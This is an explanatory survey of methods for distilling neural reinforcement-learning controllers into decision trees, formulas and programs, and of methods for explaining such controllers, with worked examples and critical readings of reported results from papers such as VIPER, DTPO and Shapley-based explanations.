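If a neural network always keeps a car within 20 centimetres of the centre of its lane, every recording of its driving comes from that strip. A tree trained on these recordings will occasionally make mistakes, and eventually one will take the car 40 centimetres off centre, where there are no recordings. The tree still returns an action, because every state leads to some leaf, but that leaf's action is based on recordings made closer to the centre. Another mistake is now more likely, and it would take the car further out.

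Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model meets the same mix of cases in use as in training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a controller violates this assumption because its own actions affect what it encounters next. They cite a bound that two of them had published earlier. If the imitator errs with probability ε in the states that the original controller visits, then over T steps

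J(imitator) ≤ J(original) + T²·ε

where J is the expected total cost and each step costs between 0 and 1.

The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can affect later steps. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, mistakes that had no effect on later states would spoil one step on average. If the first mistake ruins every step after it, the average rises to about 37. The bound allows all 100, but Ross and Bagnell found problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

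### Letting the learner drive

The remedy of Ross and colleagues is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works with many kinds of learner. For a tree, it goes as follows:

1. The network drives, and the program records each state together with the network's action. It trains a first tree on these recordings.
2. The tree drives, and the program records the states it gets into.
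3. For each of these states, the program computes which action the network would have taken.
4. It adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new tree on the whole collection, and returns to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, the engineers keep the tree that did best in validation.

In the lane example, the second round produces recordings from 40 centimetres off centre, each paired with the network's correction back towards the middle. The early trees will crash, so if the machine is safety-critical, engineers need to run them in a simulator. The network must also act sensibly in states it would never have reached by itself, because the tree is trained on the network's actions in those states.

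With enough rounds of DAgger, the bound on the extra cost falls from T²·ε to about u·T·ε, where ε is the error rate over the states collected during training and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original controller takes over immediately afterwards. If the network can steer a straying car back within a few steps, u is small, but if one wrong action causes a crash, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. The guarantee also requires a convex training problem. Training a decision tree is not convex, so for trees DAgger is a sensible heuristic without a proof.

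### Getting the costly decisions right

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this makes trees much larger than necessary, because the tree spends tests on decisions that hardly matter. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each recorded state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward expected if the network stays in control, and the minimum is the action value of the worst action available in s. The weight is therefore the most that the tree can lose by choosing badly once and leaving the rest to the network. VIPER keeps DAgger's loop but adds a step before each round of training:

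1. Let the network drive for a number of runs.
2. Label every visited state with the network's action and add it to the collection.
3. Calculate w(s) for each state, and draw a new training set from the collection in which a state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
4. Train a tree on this set with CART, a standard tree-building algorithm.
5. Let the new tree drive for the next runs and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the best tree.

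For example, suppose a car can steer left or right. On an empty road, left is worth 10 and right 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. With an obstacle on the left, right is worth 10 and left 0, so the weight is 10. The collection has ten recordings of the empty road and one of the obstacle, and the tree has only one leaf, so it must always steer the same way. If we only count disagreements, the tree steers left, because that gives one disagreement instead of ten. With VIPER's weights, it steers right, because that loses a total of 10 × 0.1 = 1 on the empty road, while steering left would lose 10 at the obstacle.

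The weights are only as accurate as the action values. Some training methods don't produce these values, so Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. The weight then measures how strongly the network favors its chosen action, so it can be large where the choice makes little difference and small where a mistake would be fatal.

### What the 2018 experiments established

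The main test was the video game Pong. Bastani and colleagues gave the tree a few numbers about the ball and the paddle, such as positions and speeds, instead of the picture on the screen. The teacher network scored the maximum of 21 points in each of 50 games. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to match it, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20 points, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. An engineer who can accept slightly worse play can therefore use a VIPER tree about one-sixth the size, which is far easier to read.

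The larger aim was to prove things about the trees. The four results rest on quite different assumptions.

| What the proof establishes | The tree | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| In a simplified Pong, the paddle never misses the ball | 31 nodes, before a repair | Perfect bounces, no friction, a minimum vertical speed, and a start in the upper half of the screen |
| A pole on a moving cart stays upright | 3 nodes were enough for full reward | Only ten time steps, a linear approximation of the motion, and a start close to upright |
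| A pole on a cart returns to its balance point | 3 nodes, with a formula in each leaf | A polynomial approximation of the motion, and a start very close to balance |
| In Atari Pong, small changes in the measurements do not change the action | 769 nodes | Nothing about the motion, but it covers only the surroundings of five sampled states |

The simplified Pong proof is the strongest because it covers a game of any length. It shows that a ball from the upper half always heads upwards again within a fixed time, and the same reasoning applies to the next bounce. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the checking program found a case in which it lost. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues used the counterexample to find a region where the tree chose a plainly bad action, and added one test at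 the top of the tree to correct it. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. With either change, the program proved in under five seconds that no further counterexamples existed.

The original network did not fail in that case, so distillation had introduced the fault. A proof attempt revealed it after fifty perfect games had not, and the tree's readable form then made the repair easy.

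The stability proof applies only to a tree that Bastani and colleagues distilled from a conventional controller, which engineers compute from the equations of motion. They used this controller because neither their first cart-pole tree nor the neural network it was distilled from was stable. Both earned full reward, but the reward only required that the pole not fall below a certain height.

Verifying the tree's robustness took less than three seconds per state. Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. But Reluplex was checking a separately trained network, and newer verifiers are much faster, so the comparison no longer measures the advantage of trees.

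### Optimising the return instead of agreement

When there are more than two actions, VIPER's weights can overemphasize small differences between them. Suppose braking gently has a value of 10, braking firmly 9.9 and accelerating 0. VIPER gives the state a weight of 10, the difference between the best and worst values, so training strongly favors braking gently over braking firmly even though their values differ by only 0.1. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) instead bases the penalty on the action the tree chooses. The penalty is V(s) − Q(s, a), which here is 0 for braking gently, 0.1 for braking firmly and 10 for accelerating. The algorithm selects the tests that reduce the total penalty over all recorded states.

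This pure cost criterion does badly in very small trees. On a cart-pole task with a maximum reward of 200, a three-node tree earned 17.8 with the cost criterion and 175.7 with plain copying. With 31 nodes, the cost criterion did better, earning 199.2 against 190.0. Li and colleagues explain that the criterion uses the network's values in states the network visits, which is justified only if the tree visits mostly the same states, and a tiny tree does not. They added a small penalty for each disagreement with the network, which raised the three-node tree's reward to 175.7. Some version of their method gave the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons on three simple tasks. In a driving simulator with pedestrians, their best tree scored 16.0, plain copying 15.4 and the network 16.6, but scores varied by six or seven points between runs, too much for a meaningful ranking.

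In a team of controllers, a tree can perform well individually but badly with its partners. Milani and colleagues first applied VIPER to each team member separately, while the other members' networks still controlled them. Their improved method, MAVIPER, grows the trees together, one level at a time. While building each tree, it predicts what the other members' finished trees will do and drops recordings in which too few of them would act correctly. In a game where two defenders have to cover two targets, each MAVIPER tree mostly tested the position of a different target, while the separately trained trees both concentrated on the same one. With depth limited to 6, single trees kept at least 75% of the networks' performance in most settings.

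### Balancing a pole with a readable tree

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student project in Germany, examined a side effect that is not visible in reward figures. In the task, a controller keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a force between −3 and 3. The teacher was a network trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning method for continuous commands. A run succeeds if the pole stays up for 1,000 steps.

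They didn't use DAgger or VIPER's weights. Instead, they added random noise to the teacher's commands while recording, so that it got into difficulties and had to recover. This also widens the strip of recorded states, although noise leads to different states from those that the tree's own mistakes produce. They also gave the tree a calculated input, which they call pole urgency:

urgency = θ + K·ω

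where θ is the pole's angle, ω the speed at which the angle changes, and K a constant. If K is 0.2, a pole that leans by 0.1 and swings back at 0.5 has an urgency of 0, and one that leans by 0.1 and swings outwards at 0.5 has an urgency of 0.2. One test on urgency separates the two cases, much as a linear predicate would.

With a maximum depth of 7, the tree succeeded in all 50 test runs. But each leaf holds one fixed force, so the tree can't gradually reduce its push as the pole approaches the vertical. The force keeps reversing as the pole crosses a threshold, so the pole never settles. Al-Tamari and Kadour plot this chattering without giving its frequency and warn that it could wear out real machinery. They suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter. That would reduce the wear but delay corrections, and the force on the cart would no longer be the one written in the leaf.

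The paper also states that its results mathematically prove bounded-input bounded-output stability, which means that limited disturbances can cause only limited movements. Fifty successful runs can't prove this, because they show only that the pole stayed up in those runs, from those starting positions. A proof would have to cover every permitted disturbance, as the 2018 stability proof covered every state in its small region. The paper also puts the swing at about 0.5 radians on either side, but a run counts as failed beyond 0.209 radians, so any run with a swing that large would have failed. One of the figures must be wrong, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

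### Pruning a tree after distillation

Engineers can also distil a large tree first and shrink it later. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, which was still under revision, began with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Even before pruning, the trees matched their teachers on some tasks and fell far behind on others. These are some of their average rewards:

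| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Moon landing with a few fixed commands | 149 | 233 |
| Moon landing with continuous commands | 262 | 236 |
| Two-legged walking | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Two-legged running (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

They compared three ways of pruning. The simplest removes everything below a chosen depth. Another turns a node into a leaf once nearly all its recordings have the same action. Their own method counts how often the running controller visits each node, removes the least visited nodes in batches, and measures the reward after each batch. If the reward has dropped too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing half of it.

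The user limits how far the reward may drop, both with each cut and overall. With a starting reward of 200, the user might allow a loss of 10 per cut and set a floor of 140. The first cut must then keep the reward at 190 or above. If the reward falls to exactly 190, the next cut may lower it to 180, and so on down to 140. The program logs every accepted cut with its measured effect, so a reviewer can follow how the large tree became the small one.

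Ringer and Tokic found that their method did best on most tasks. In the moon-landing task with continuous commands, a tree with 32 leaves earned a reward of 206, which was 78% of the network's. An intermediate tree with 116 leaves had earned only 138. Rewards in this task varied by roughly 90 to 165 points between runs, so part of the apparent recovery may be chance.

They recognise that rarely visited nodes may be crucial, so they measure the reward after each cut. But an average over test runs protects only against losses that occur in those runs. In the earlier example, a skid happens on one journey in 2,000. A benchmark of 100 journeys has a 95% chance of containing no such skid, and the program would then delete the branch that handles it because the measured reward would not fall. The approximate trees of Kinská and colleagues have the same weakness, although their model checker computes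 the exact effect on the average. For a safety-critical machine, engineers would have to protect such branches by hand or deliberately include the dangerous states in the benchmark.

VIPER's good results on simple tasks do not reliably carry over to harder ones. *DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested VIPER with teachers trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. VIPER's tree matched the teacher at balancing a pole, but it scored 0.55 to the teacher's 0.97 in a locked-door puzzle and 164 to the teacher's 283 in a moon-landing task. Researchers have little incentive to tune a rival method, so these figures may understate what VIPER can do.

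### Why 99% agreement can mislead

If a controller makes 50 decisions a second and a tree agrees with it 99% of the time (a fidelity of 99%), the two disagree 1,800 times an hour on average. These disagreements could be spread across the hour or fall within a single stretch of 36 seconds. One tree might disagree only on an empty motorway, where it coasts while the network would have accelerated very slightly. Another tree with the same fidelity might copy every routine decision but fail to brake in every emergency, if emergencies make up 1% of the decisions.

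Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a robot starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy goes left and takes a turn-off shortly before the end to reach the full reward. The right end of the corridor holds a slightly smaller reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the turn-off, but it misses the turn-off and gets no reward. Always going right earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere.

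Something similar happened with real distilled trees in Pong. Li and colleagues trained VIPER with and without the step in which the tree plays the game and collects new states. They rated the two resulting trees as equally faithful, but the one trained without this step lost its games by an average of 7.6 points, while the other scored the full 21.

Low agreement between the tree and the network is still a useful warning on some tasks, although high agreement doesn't rule out a disastrous gap in performance. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) compared agreement with a measure meant to capture behaviour in the loop, for which they ran the network and the tree to the end from the same 400 states and compared the rewards. On a task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley, agreement predicted the tree's performance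 better than this measure did. In their car-racing experiments with another type of simplified controller, versions with agreement of up to about 60% were practically unusable.

### A surrogate for a team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to use decision trees to show that neural networks are safe. In their simulation, five drones move on a 20 by 20 grid, exchange messages and try to reach three targets within 200 steps. Each drone's network is imitated by a tree, and a model checker analyses the trees. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases, compared with 78.2% when they used only the drones' raw measurements, without inputs the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target.

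To get from a tree to its network, they use a bound:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H·ε

where p is the probability of an accident, H the number of steps and ε the rate of disagreement. The idea behind it is simple. As long as the tree and the network choose the same actions from the same start, they produce the same journey, so an accident that happens only to the network requires an earlier disagreement. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, however, the added term is 4.2. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound excludes nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To limit the added risk to one percentage point over 200 steps, the trees would need a fidelity of 99.995%.

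The researchers therefore simulated the networks directly for 10,000 episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. The agreement is reassuring, but the simulations alone can estimate the networks' collision rate. The trees add a structure that a person or a program can search for the causes of collisions. Each tree has about 1,800 tests, too many for a person to read in full, so the researchers suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes on the paths to collision-prone leaves.

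Farooq and Iqbal also looked at where the disagreements occurred, which few studies do. They found that 7% were in states where another drone was within two cells. How reliable the tree is near a collision depends on how common such states are, which the paper doesn't report. If they make up 7% of all states, the tree is as unreliable there as elsewhere. If they make up 1%, it is about seven times as unreliable there.

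The calculation for the trees also has gaps. The model checker analyses drones in pairs and represents the others by statistics from earlier runs. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from this approximation at 1.68 percentage points. That is larger than their 1% limit on collision risk, yet they conclude that the risk would still be well below the limit.

### Different data and tests for the two roles

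A distilled tree can outperform the neural network it replaces. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), trees distilled from a PPO network managed a simulated electricity grid. Over 100 test episodes, the decision tree earned 23.3% more reward than the network, mainly because it kept the grid running for longer. But in one scenario it briefly overloaded a power line. The average reward alone would not show this, so a replacement tree also needs separate checks of its safety limits.

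A surrogate tree never controls the machine, so its mistakes can't lead the machine into unfamiliar states. The states that matter are those the network visits and those a gust of wind or a faulty sensor could push it into. DAgger and VIPER are less suitable here because they add states to the training data that only the tree's own mistakes lead to. Li and colleagues point out that the network may never encounter some of these states, yet they still influence the tree's structure. They compared trees of at most 80 nodes in Pong. Their tree, trained only on the network's games, visited states closer to the network's than VIPER's tree did (a gap of 0.09 versus 0.34, where 0 means no difference).

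VIPER's weights can also make a tree less reliable as an explanation of the neural controller. They give little importance to decisions that barely affect the outcome, which is sensible if the tree itself drives the car. But an investigator may want to know why a car changed lanes on an empty road, and the tree may be wrong about that choice because it had little weight in training. A surrogate should therefore come with its fidelity in each relevant group of states, such as normal driving, heavy braking and sensor faults, and with the number of cases behind each figure. The counts matter because a sample of 20,000 decisions contains only about two from a situation that makes up one decision in 10,000.

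### Camera images, many joints and real machines

Most of these tasks have only a few inputs, each with a clear meaning. Dahlin and colleagues instead used a simulated racing car that steered from images of 96 by 96 pixels, which gave the tree 9,216 brightness values to test. Trees of depth 16 matched the network on a single track, and three tracks together required depth 20. But a test such as "pixel 4,017 is darker than 0.3" refers to nothing a driver would recognise, so such a tree is about as opaque as a network.

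The good scores also came from favourable conditions. The car always started at the same point, and the researchers split the recorded frames at random into training and validation sets. Successive frames are almost identical, so the training set contained a near copy of most validation frames. The experiment doesn't show how the trees would perform on a new track or with a shadow on the road. In the Pong experiments, the tree received positions and speeds instead of images. A real machine would need another program to extract these from its camera images. If that program misjudges the distance to a pedestrian, even a readable tree with correct rules will act on the wrong distance.

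Controllers for machines with many joints are hard to distill even when their input contains no images. For HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, Bastani and colleagues got 96% of their network's reward with a tree of 9,757 nodes, or nearly 4,900 leaves. Ringer and Tokic stopped at 1,024 leaves and got 56% of the reward of their own network, which was twice as good as Bastani's. Neither tree is small enough for a person to follow as a whole.

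All of these experiments ran in simulators or games. A simulator supplies exact measurements, applies every command immediately and doesn't wear out, so the experiments don't show how a chattering tree would affect a gearbox or how a threshold behaves when sensor noise keeps pushing the measurement across it. Ringer and Tokic also did not test their trees with people, and measured interpretability only by the number of leaves. They note that a larger tree with familiar inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one, and call for user studies to find out.

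## Other ways to explain a controller, and how well they hold up

Instead of distilling a network into a tree, engineers can train a readable controller directly, or they can keep the network as the controller and explain its decisions afterwards.

### Training a tree without a teacher

A small decision tree that copies an expert may waste its few tests on a strategy too complex for it to represent. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated car that drives 50 units on a road with three lanes. The first lane earns 0.9 points per unit. The other two earn a full point, but hitting a pothole subtracts 5. A driver who knows where every pothole is can score about 50, and one who stays in the first lane scores about 45. A tree with only a few tests can't store the positions of all the potholes, so it should stay in the first lane. If it copies the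 driver who knows them all, it changes lanes in the wrong places and hits potholes.

Topin and colleagues avoid this by making the construction of the tree part of the task. The learning program receives only a lower and an upper bound for each measurement, and it can pay a small penalty to narrow them. A decision on the pothole road might go as follows:

1. The program starts with the information that the car is somewhere between 0 and 50.
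2. It pays to test whether the position is above 25. The answer is yes, so the bounds become 25 and 50.
3. It chooses a lane. The car moves, and the bounds return to 0 and 50.

Because the choices depend only on the bounds, they always form a decision tree, even if a neural network learned them. Each test is an inner node and each choice of lane is a leaf. A short procedure extracts the tree by following both answers to every test. The penalty discourages unnecessary tests, and engineers can also limit the number of tests per decision.

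The best version of this method scored 49.2 on the pothole road with trees about ten levels deep. VIPER's trees scored 46.3, with an average depth of six or nine levels depending on the teacher. Another version of the direct method scored 45.4 with about one test on average, which is little more than the rule to stay in the first lane. In a production task where the controller must make items in the right order, both approaches earned about the same reward, but direct training needed trees about four levels deep instead of six. These are all toy problems with very few inputs.

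Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simpler method called DTPO, which grows a new tree in every round:

1. Begin with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Let the tree control the machine for 10,000 steps, and estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected.
3. Raise the target probability of the actions that did better, lower it for those that did worse, and fit a new tree to these targets.
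4. Keep the new tree only if it improves the training objective, and return to step 2.
5. Every ten rounds, reduce each leaf to its most probable action and test the result. After 1,500 rounds, return the best tree found.

They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 simulated tasks, limiting each tree to 16 leaves. They also trained neural networks without this limit, using two standard methods: DQN, which learns action values, and PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly. The table shows average scores over three training runs for some of the tasks.

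| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | Better of the two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 367 | 494 | 493 |
| Swinging the pole up first | 444 | 414 | 599 |
| Holding a pendulum upright (0 is best) | −207 | −628 | −149 |
| Crossing a large frozen lake | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Crossing a three-dimensional grid | 0 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
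| Switching traffic lights | 28.2 | 26.3 | 29.8 |

Even with the better tree, the limit of 16 leaves lowered the score by 5% at the traffic lights and 26% in the swing-up task, with no measurable loss in pole balancing. Vos and Verwer report that a tree beat both networks on four of the 17 tasks, but none of those leads exceeds one standard error, so it is safer to call them ties.

VIPER did better than DTPO on ten tasks and worse on seven. VIPER scored 0 on the grid because its DQN teacher scored 0. DTPO did badly on the large lake, where PPO, the method it is based on, also failed. Whether engineers should distil a tree or train it directly therefore depends largely on which kind of learning suits the task.

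Vos and Verwer also varied the number of leaves and kept the best of six runs. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal pole balancing and 16 for the pendulum. For the swing-up task, they report 64 leaves in the text but 128 in the figure caption.

One of their smaller swing-up trees has 29 nodes, perhaps too many to take in at once, but its parts are readable. It first separates cart positions at or below −0.897 and above 0.912, and the branches for the two sides mirror each other, although nobody built left-right symmetry into the program. The two thresholds differ slightly in magnitude, and nothing in the physics explains the difference, so not every decimal in a learned tree has a physical meaning.

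### Formulas in the leaves

The trees above choose among a few fixed commands. Steering and braking need finer control, and the pole-balancing tree of Al-Tamari and Kadour chattered because each leaf held a single force. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, put a short formula in each leaf instead. One leaf of their moon-landing tree applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the angular velocity is positive. It sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. The command varies smoothly within a leaf but can still jump at the border between two leaves.

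Hard yes-or-no tests make such a tree difficult to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect and occasionally switches the controller to a completely different command, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the threshold. Earlier methods trained a soft tree, which gives weight to both branches, such as 70% to the left and 30% to the right, and made the tests hard only at the end. This conversion can ruin the controller. In a lane-keeping task, a soft tree scored 465 before the conversion and −43,526 afterwards. Paleja and colleagues use hard tests whenever the tree drives and use the soft version only to calculate the adjustments. Engineers then deploy the same tree that earned the reward in training.

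The formulas can use more or fewer variables, which changes both readability and performance:

| Content of each leaf | Moon landing | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed command | 192 (32 leaves) | 374 (16 leaves) |
| Formula with one variable | 190 (8 leaves) | 438 (16 leaves) |
| Formula with two variables | 258 (8 leaves) | 459 (16 leaves) |
| Formula with all variables | 301 (8 leaves) | 477 (16 leaves) |
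| Largest network, for comparison | 299 | 478 |

A landing counts as successful above 200 points, and the tree with one variable per formula averages just under that. It scores 36% lower than the network, while in lane keeping the same restriction lowers the score by only 8%. The trees that match the networks use all 8 or all 12 variables in their formulas, and few people could predict the result of such a formula without a calculator.

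A small loss of reward can also hide a large loss of safety. On a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, a four-leaf tree with two variables per formula made no unsafe lane changes in ten test journeys. With one variable per formula, a four-leaf tree made 30, although its reward was only 6% lower. An engineer who chose the simpler tree by its reward would have missed this. (None of the trees caused a collision, but ten journeys are far too few to measure the risk of one.)

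Paleja and colleagues also used DAgger to distill trees from their largest network. Among trees with fixed commands in the leaves, direct training did better on three of the six tasks and DAgger distillation did better on the other three. On a figure-eight road, the distilled tree scored 1,114 with 16 leaves, which was higher than any directly trained tree and roughly matched its teacher's 1,104. So these experiments give no general reason to prefer direct training.

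### Short programs and formulas

Kohler and colleagues convert distilled trees into short Python programs, which an engineer can edit like any other software. A test in these programs may compare two variables, such as the heights of the ball and paddle in Pong. The test stays easy to understand because the difference between the two heights is a distance.

With 64 nodes, these programs matched or surpassed the original networks on six of eight Atari games. Trees that tested only one variable at a time fell far short, however many nodes they had. The programs received the positions of objects from the game's memory, so they didn't have to detect objects in images. They also matched the networks for two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. In the original version of Pong, VIPER's weighting did not improve on plain DAgger, contrary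 to what Bastani and colleagues found in their own version of the game.

Other researchers replace the tree with a single formula. In symbolic regression, a program combines variables, constants and operations into many candidate formulas. It scores each candidate by how well it reproduces recorded commands, deducts points for length, and varies the best ones over many rounds. Suppose a network balancing a pole pushes with force 1 when the pole leans by 0.1 and isn't turning, force 1 when it is upright and turning at 0.5, and force 2 when it leans by 0.1 and turns at 0.5. The formula 10·θ + 2·ω, where θ is the lean and ω the turning speed, reproduces all three commands. A tree with a fixed force at each leaf could only approximate this formula in steps.

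A program can also search for formulas that earn a high reward, without any recordings. Topin and colleagues mention that Hein, Udluft and Runkler used a genetic algorithm to build policies from algebraic functions. Kohler and colleagues object that researchers have tested several earlier program and formula methods only on toy problems.

Formulas also behave differently from trees outside the states used in training. A tree with fixed commands can only issue a command from one of its leaves, but a formula with a squared term may produce an excessive force when a measurement is slightly larger than usual, so engineers have to limit its output separately.

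### Explaining a network that stays in charge

One common method of making a saliency map blurs a small patch of the image, runs the network again, records how much the scores of the possible actions change, and repeats this for each patch. Other methods calculate the effect of tiny changes to each pixel or mask whole objects. If the brake lights of the car in front are bright on the map, the controller's output is sensitive to them. But they would be just as bright if the controller responded to them by speeding up, because, as Kohler and colleagues point out, such maps do not show how the controller uses its inputs.

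Shapley values divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way to share a prize among players. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the share of input i as

φᵢ = Σ [|C|!·(n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set C of inputs without i, and f(C) is the average probability of the action when only the inputs in C are known. With two inputs, the share is simply the average of two effects: that of learning the input first and that of learning it second.

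The monitor from an earlier example brakes if the gap is at most 10 metres or if the front car is braking. If the gap is that short in 10% of all states and the front car independently brakes in 20%, the monitor brakes in 28% of states. It is currently braking, 50 metres behind a braking car.

1. With neither input known, the probability of braking is 0.28. With only the gap known, it is 0.2, since the front car may or may not be braking. With only the front car known, or with both inputs known, it is 1.
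2. Learning the gap first changes the probability by 0.2 − 0.28 = −0.08, and learning it second changes nothing. The gap's share is −0.04.
3. Learning about the front car first adds 0.72, and learning about it second adds 0.8. Its share is 0.76.

The shares add up to 0.72, the difference between 1 and 0.28. They correctly show that the front car caused the braking and that the large gap counted slightly against it. The tree's path, however, listed the gap as if it were part of the reason for braking.

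The shares depend on the traffic as well as the controller. In a traffic jam where the front car brakes in 60% of states, the same monitor brakes in 64%. The front car's share of the same decision falls from 0.76 to 0.38, although neither the rule nor the situation has changed. Beechey and Şimşek average over the states that the controller itself visits, which keeps the combinations of measurements realistic. But an investigator comparing two cars needs to check that both sets of averages come from similar traffic.

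The same calculation can explain the result of a decision as well as the decision itself. Beechey and Şimşek also ask how much total reward would change if the controller lacked certain inputs in one state and acted normally everywhere else. This is often more useful to a safety engineer, because an input can strongly affect a choice that hardly matters.

The computation doubles with each additional input. The controllers on the I-94 highway have 19 inputs, so explaining one decision exactly requires 524,288 combinations, each averaged over many states. Beechey and Şimşek therefore train further models to estimate the shares. They prove that the estimates are exact if these models are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution, but real training doesn't guarantee this. Engineers then have to trust one learned model to explain another.

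### Counterfactuals and explanations in words

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the state that would have led to a different action. It suits people who want to know why the controller took one action rather than another. For decision trees, Paleja and colleagues describe a fast way to find the smallest such change, which they use to check robustness. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of states. For every leaf whose command differs from the current one, a program measures how far each variable would have to move to enter the leaf's box, and takes the largest of these distances as the distance to that box. It then selects the nearest box.

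Suppose a tree brakes if the gap is at most 10 metres, or if the gap is at most 20 metres and the car is driving faster than 15 metres per second. With a gap of 18 metres and a speed of 12 metres per second, it doesn't brake. Meeting the first rule would require the gap to shrink by 8 metres, and meeting the second would require the speed to rise by slightly more than 3 metres per second. The second change is smaller, so the explanation is that the car would have braked if it had been going just over 15 metres per second. The published formula uses the smallest change in any variable for each rule instead of the largest, so it would give 0 here because the gap is already within the second rule's limit. The method also requires a choice about how to compare metres with metres per second, and different units could produce a different explanation.

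For a decision tree, the time needed to find the smallest change to the state that alters the command grows only in proportion to the size of the tree and the number of inputs. For a neural network, finding the smallest change is a verification problem, with the same difficulties as the problems that Reluplex and its successors were built to solve. Checking a proposed change is easy, because the engineer only has to run the network on the altered state. An engineer can therefore take counterfactuals from a surrogate tree and discard those that leave the network's command unchanged. The remaining ones are true of the network, though a smaller change might also have been enough.

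Some counterfactuals describe states that can't occur. An investigator learns little from "The car would have braked if the gap had been 10 metres" if the controller always brakes long before the gap gets that small. A useful search for counterfactuals has to consider only states the machine could reach.

Language models can explain a controller's decisions in ordinary sentences. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distil a controller into a decision tree with DAgger, extract the path that leads to the current decision, and give it to a language model with a description of the task and some examples. They tested this on simulated rescue robots that search rooms and clear rubble. They had written the robots' policies by hand, so they knew the real reason for every action.

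The path made the biggest difference when an action was compatible with two strategies. When the robot's strategy was to search all the rooms first, GPT-4 identified it in 90% of such cases if given the path, but never if given examples of the robot's behaviour or no information about its behaviour. Without the path, it assumed that a rescue robot would clear rubble as soon as possible. A plausible explanation can thus come from general knowledge of the task rather than from the controller. Kohler and colleagues suspect that this also happens with a method in which a language model explains a controller's polynomial equations.

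Even with the path, GPT-4 correctly named the robot's specific goal in only 35% of the ambiguous search cases. Each of these figures is based on 20 decisions. Explanations given with the path contained fewer invented details than those given without it, but participants in the accompanying study could not reliably spot the remaining ones.

Errors can enter when the tree copies the controller and again when the language model describes the path through the tree. If the tree is right 98% of the time and the text 90%, independently of each other, both are right in about 88% of cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the text matches the controller's real decision process. Their accuracy figures also come from hand-written policies, because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a neural network's actions to check the text against.

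### Testing explanations by changing something

If an explanation names a cause, researchers can test it by changing that cause and checking whether the controller responds as predicted. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that few researchers had run such tests. It examined 46 claims about learned controllers that researchers had supported with saliency maps, and only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that a game-playing network had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

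Atrey and colleagues ran their own test on the game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Networks often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, which earns many points. In one saliency map, the tunnel was bright, so it seemed that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues then moved the tunnel to a different place. The bright area did not follow it, even when they also mirrored the ball and the paddle.

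This refutes the claim that the network aims at tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't show that the original map was wrong about the original image, since the network may have learned something that applies only to one side of the screen. The mistake was inferring a general strategy from a picture of one moment. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which researchers have to test by other means. They studied one training method and two games, but their procedure would work equally well for a driving simulator, where engineers can move a pedestrian and see whether the controller reacts.

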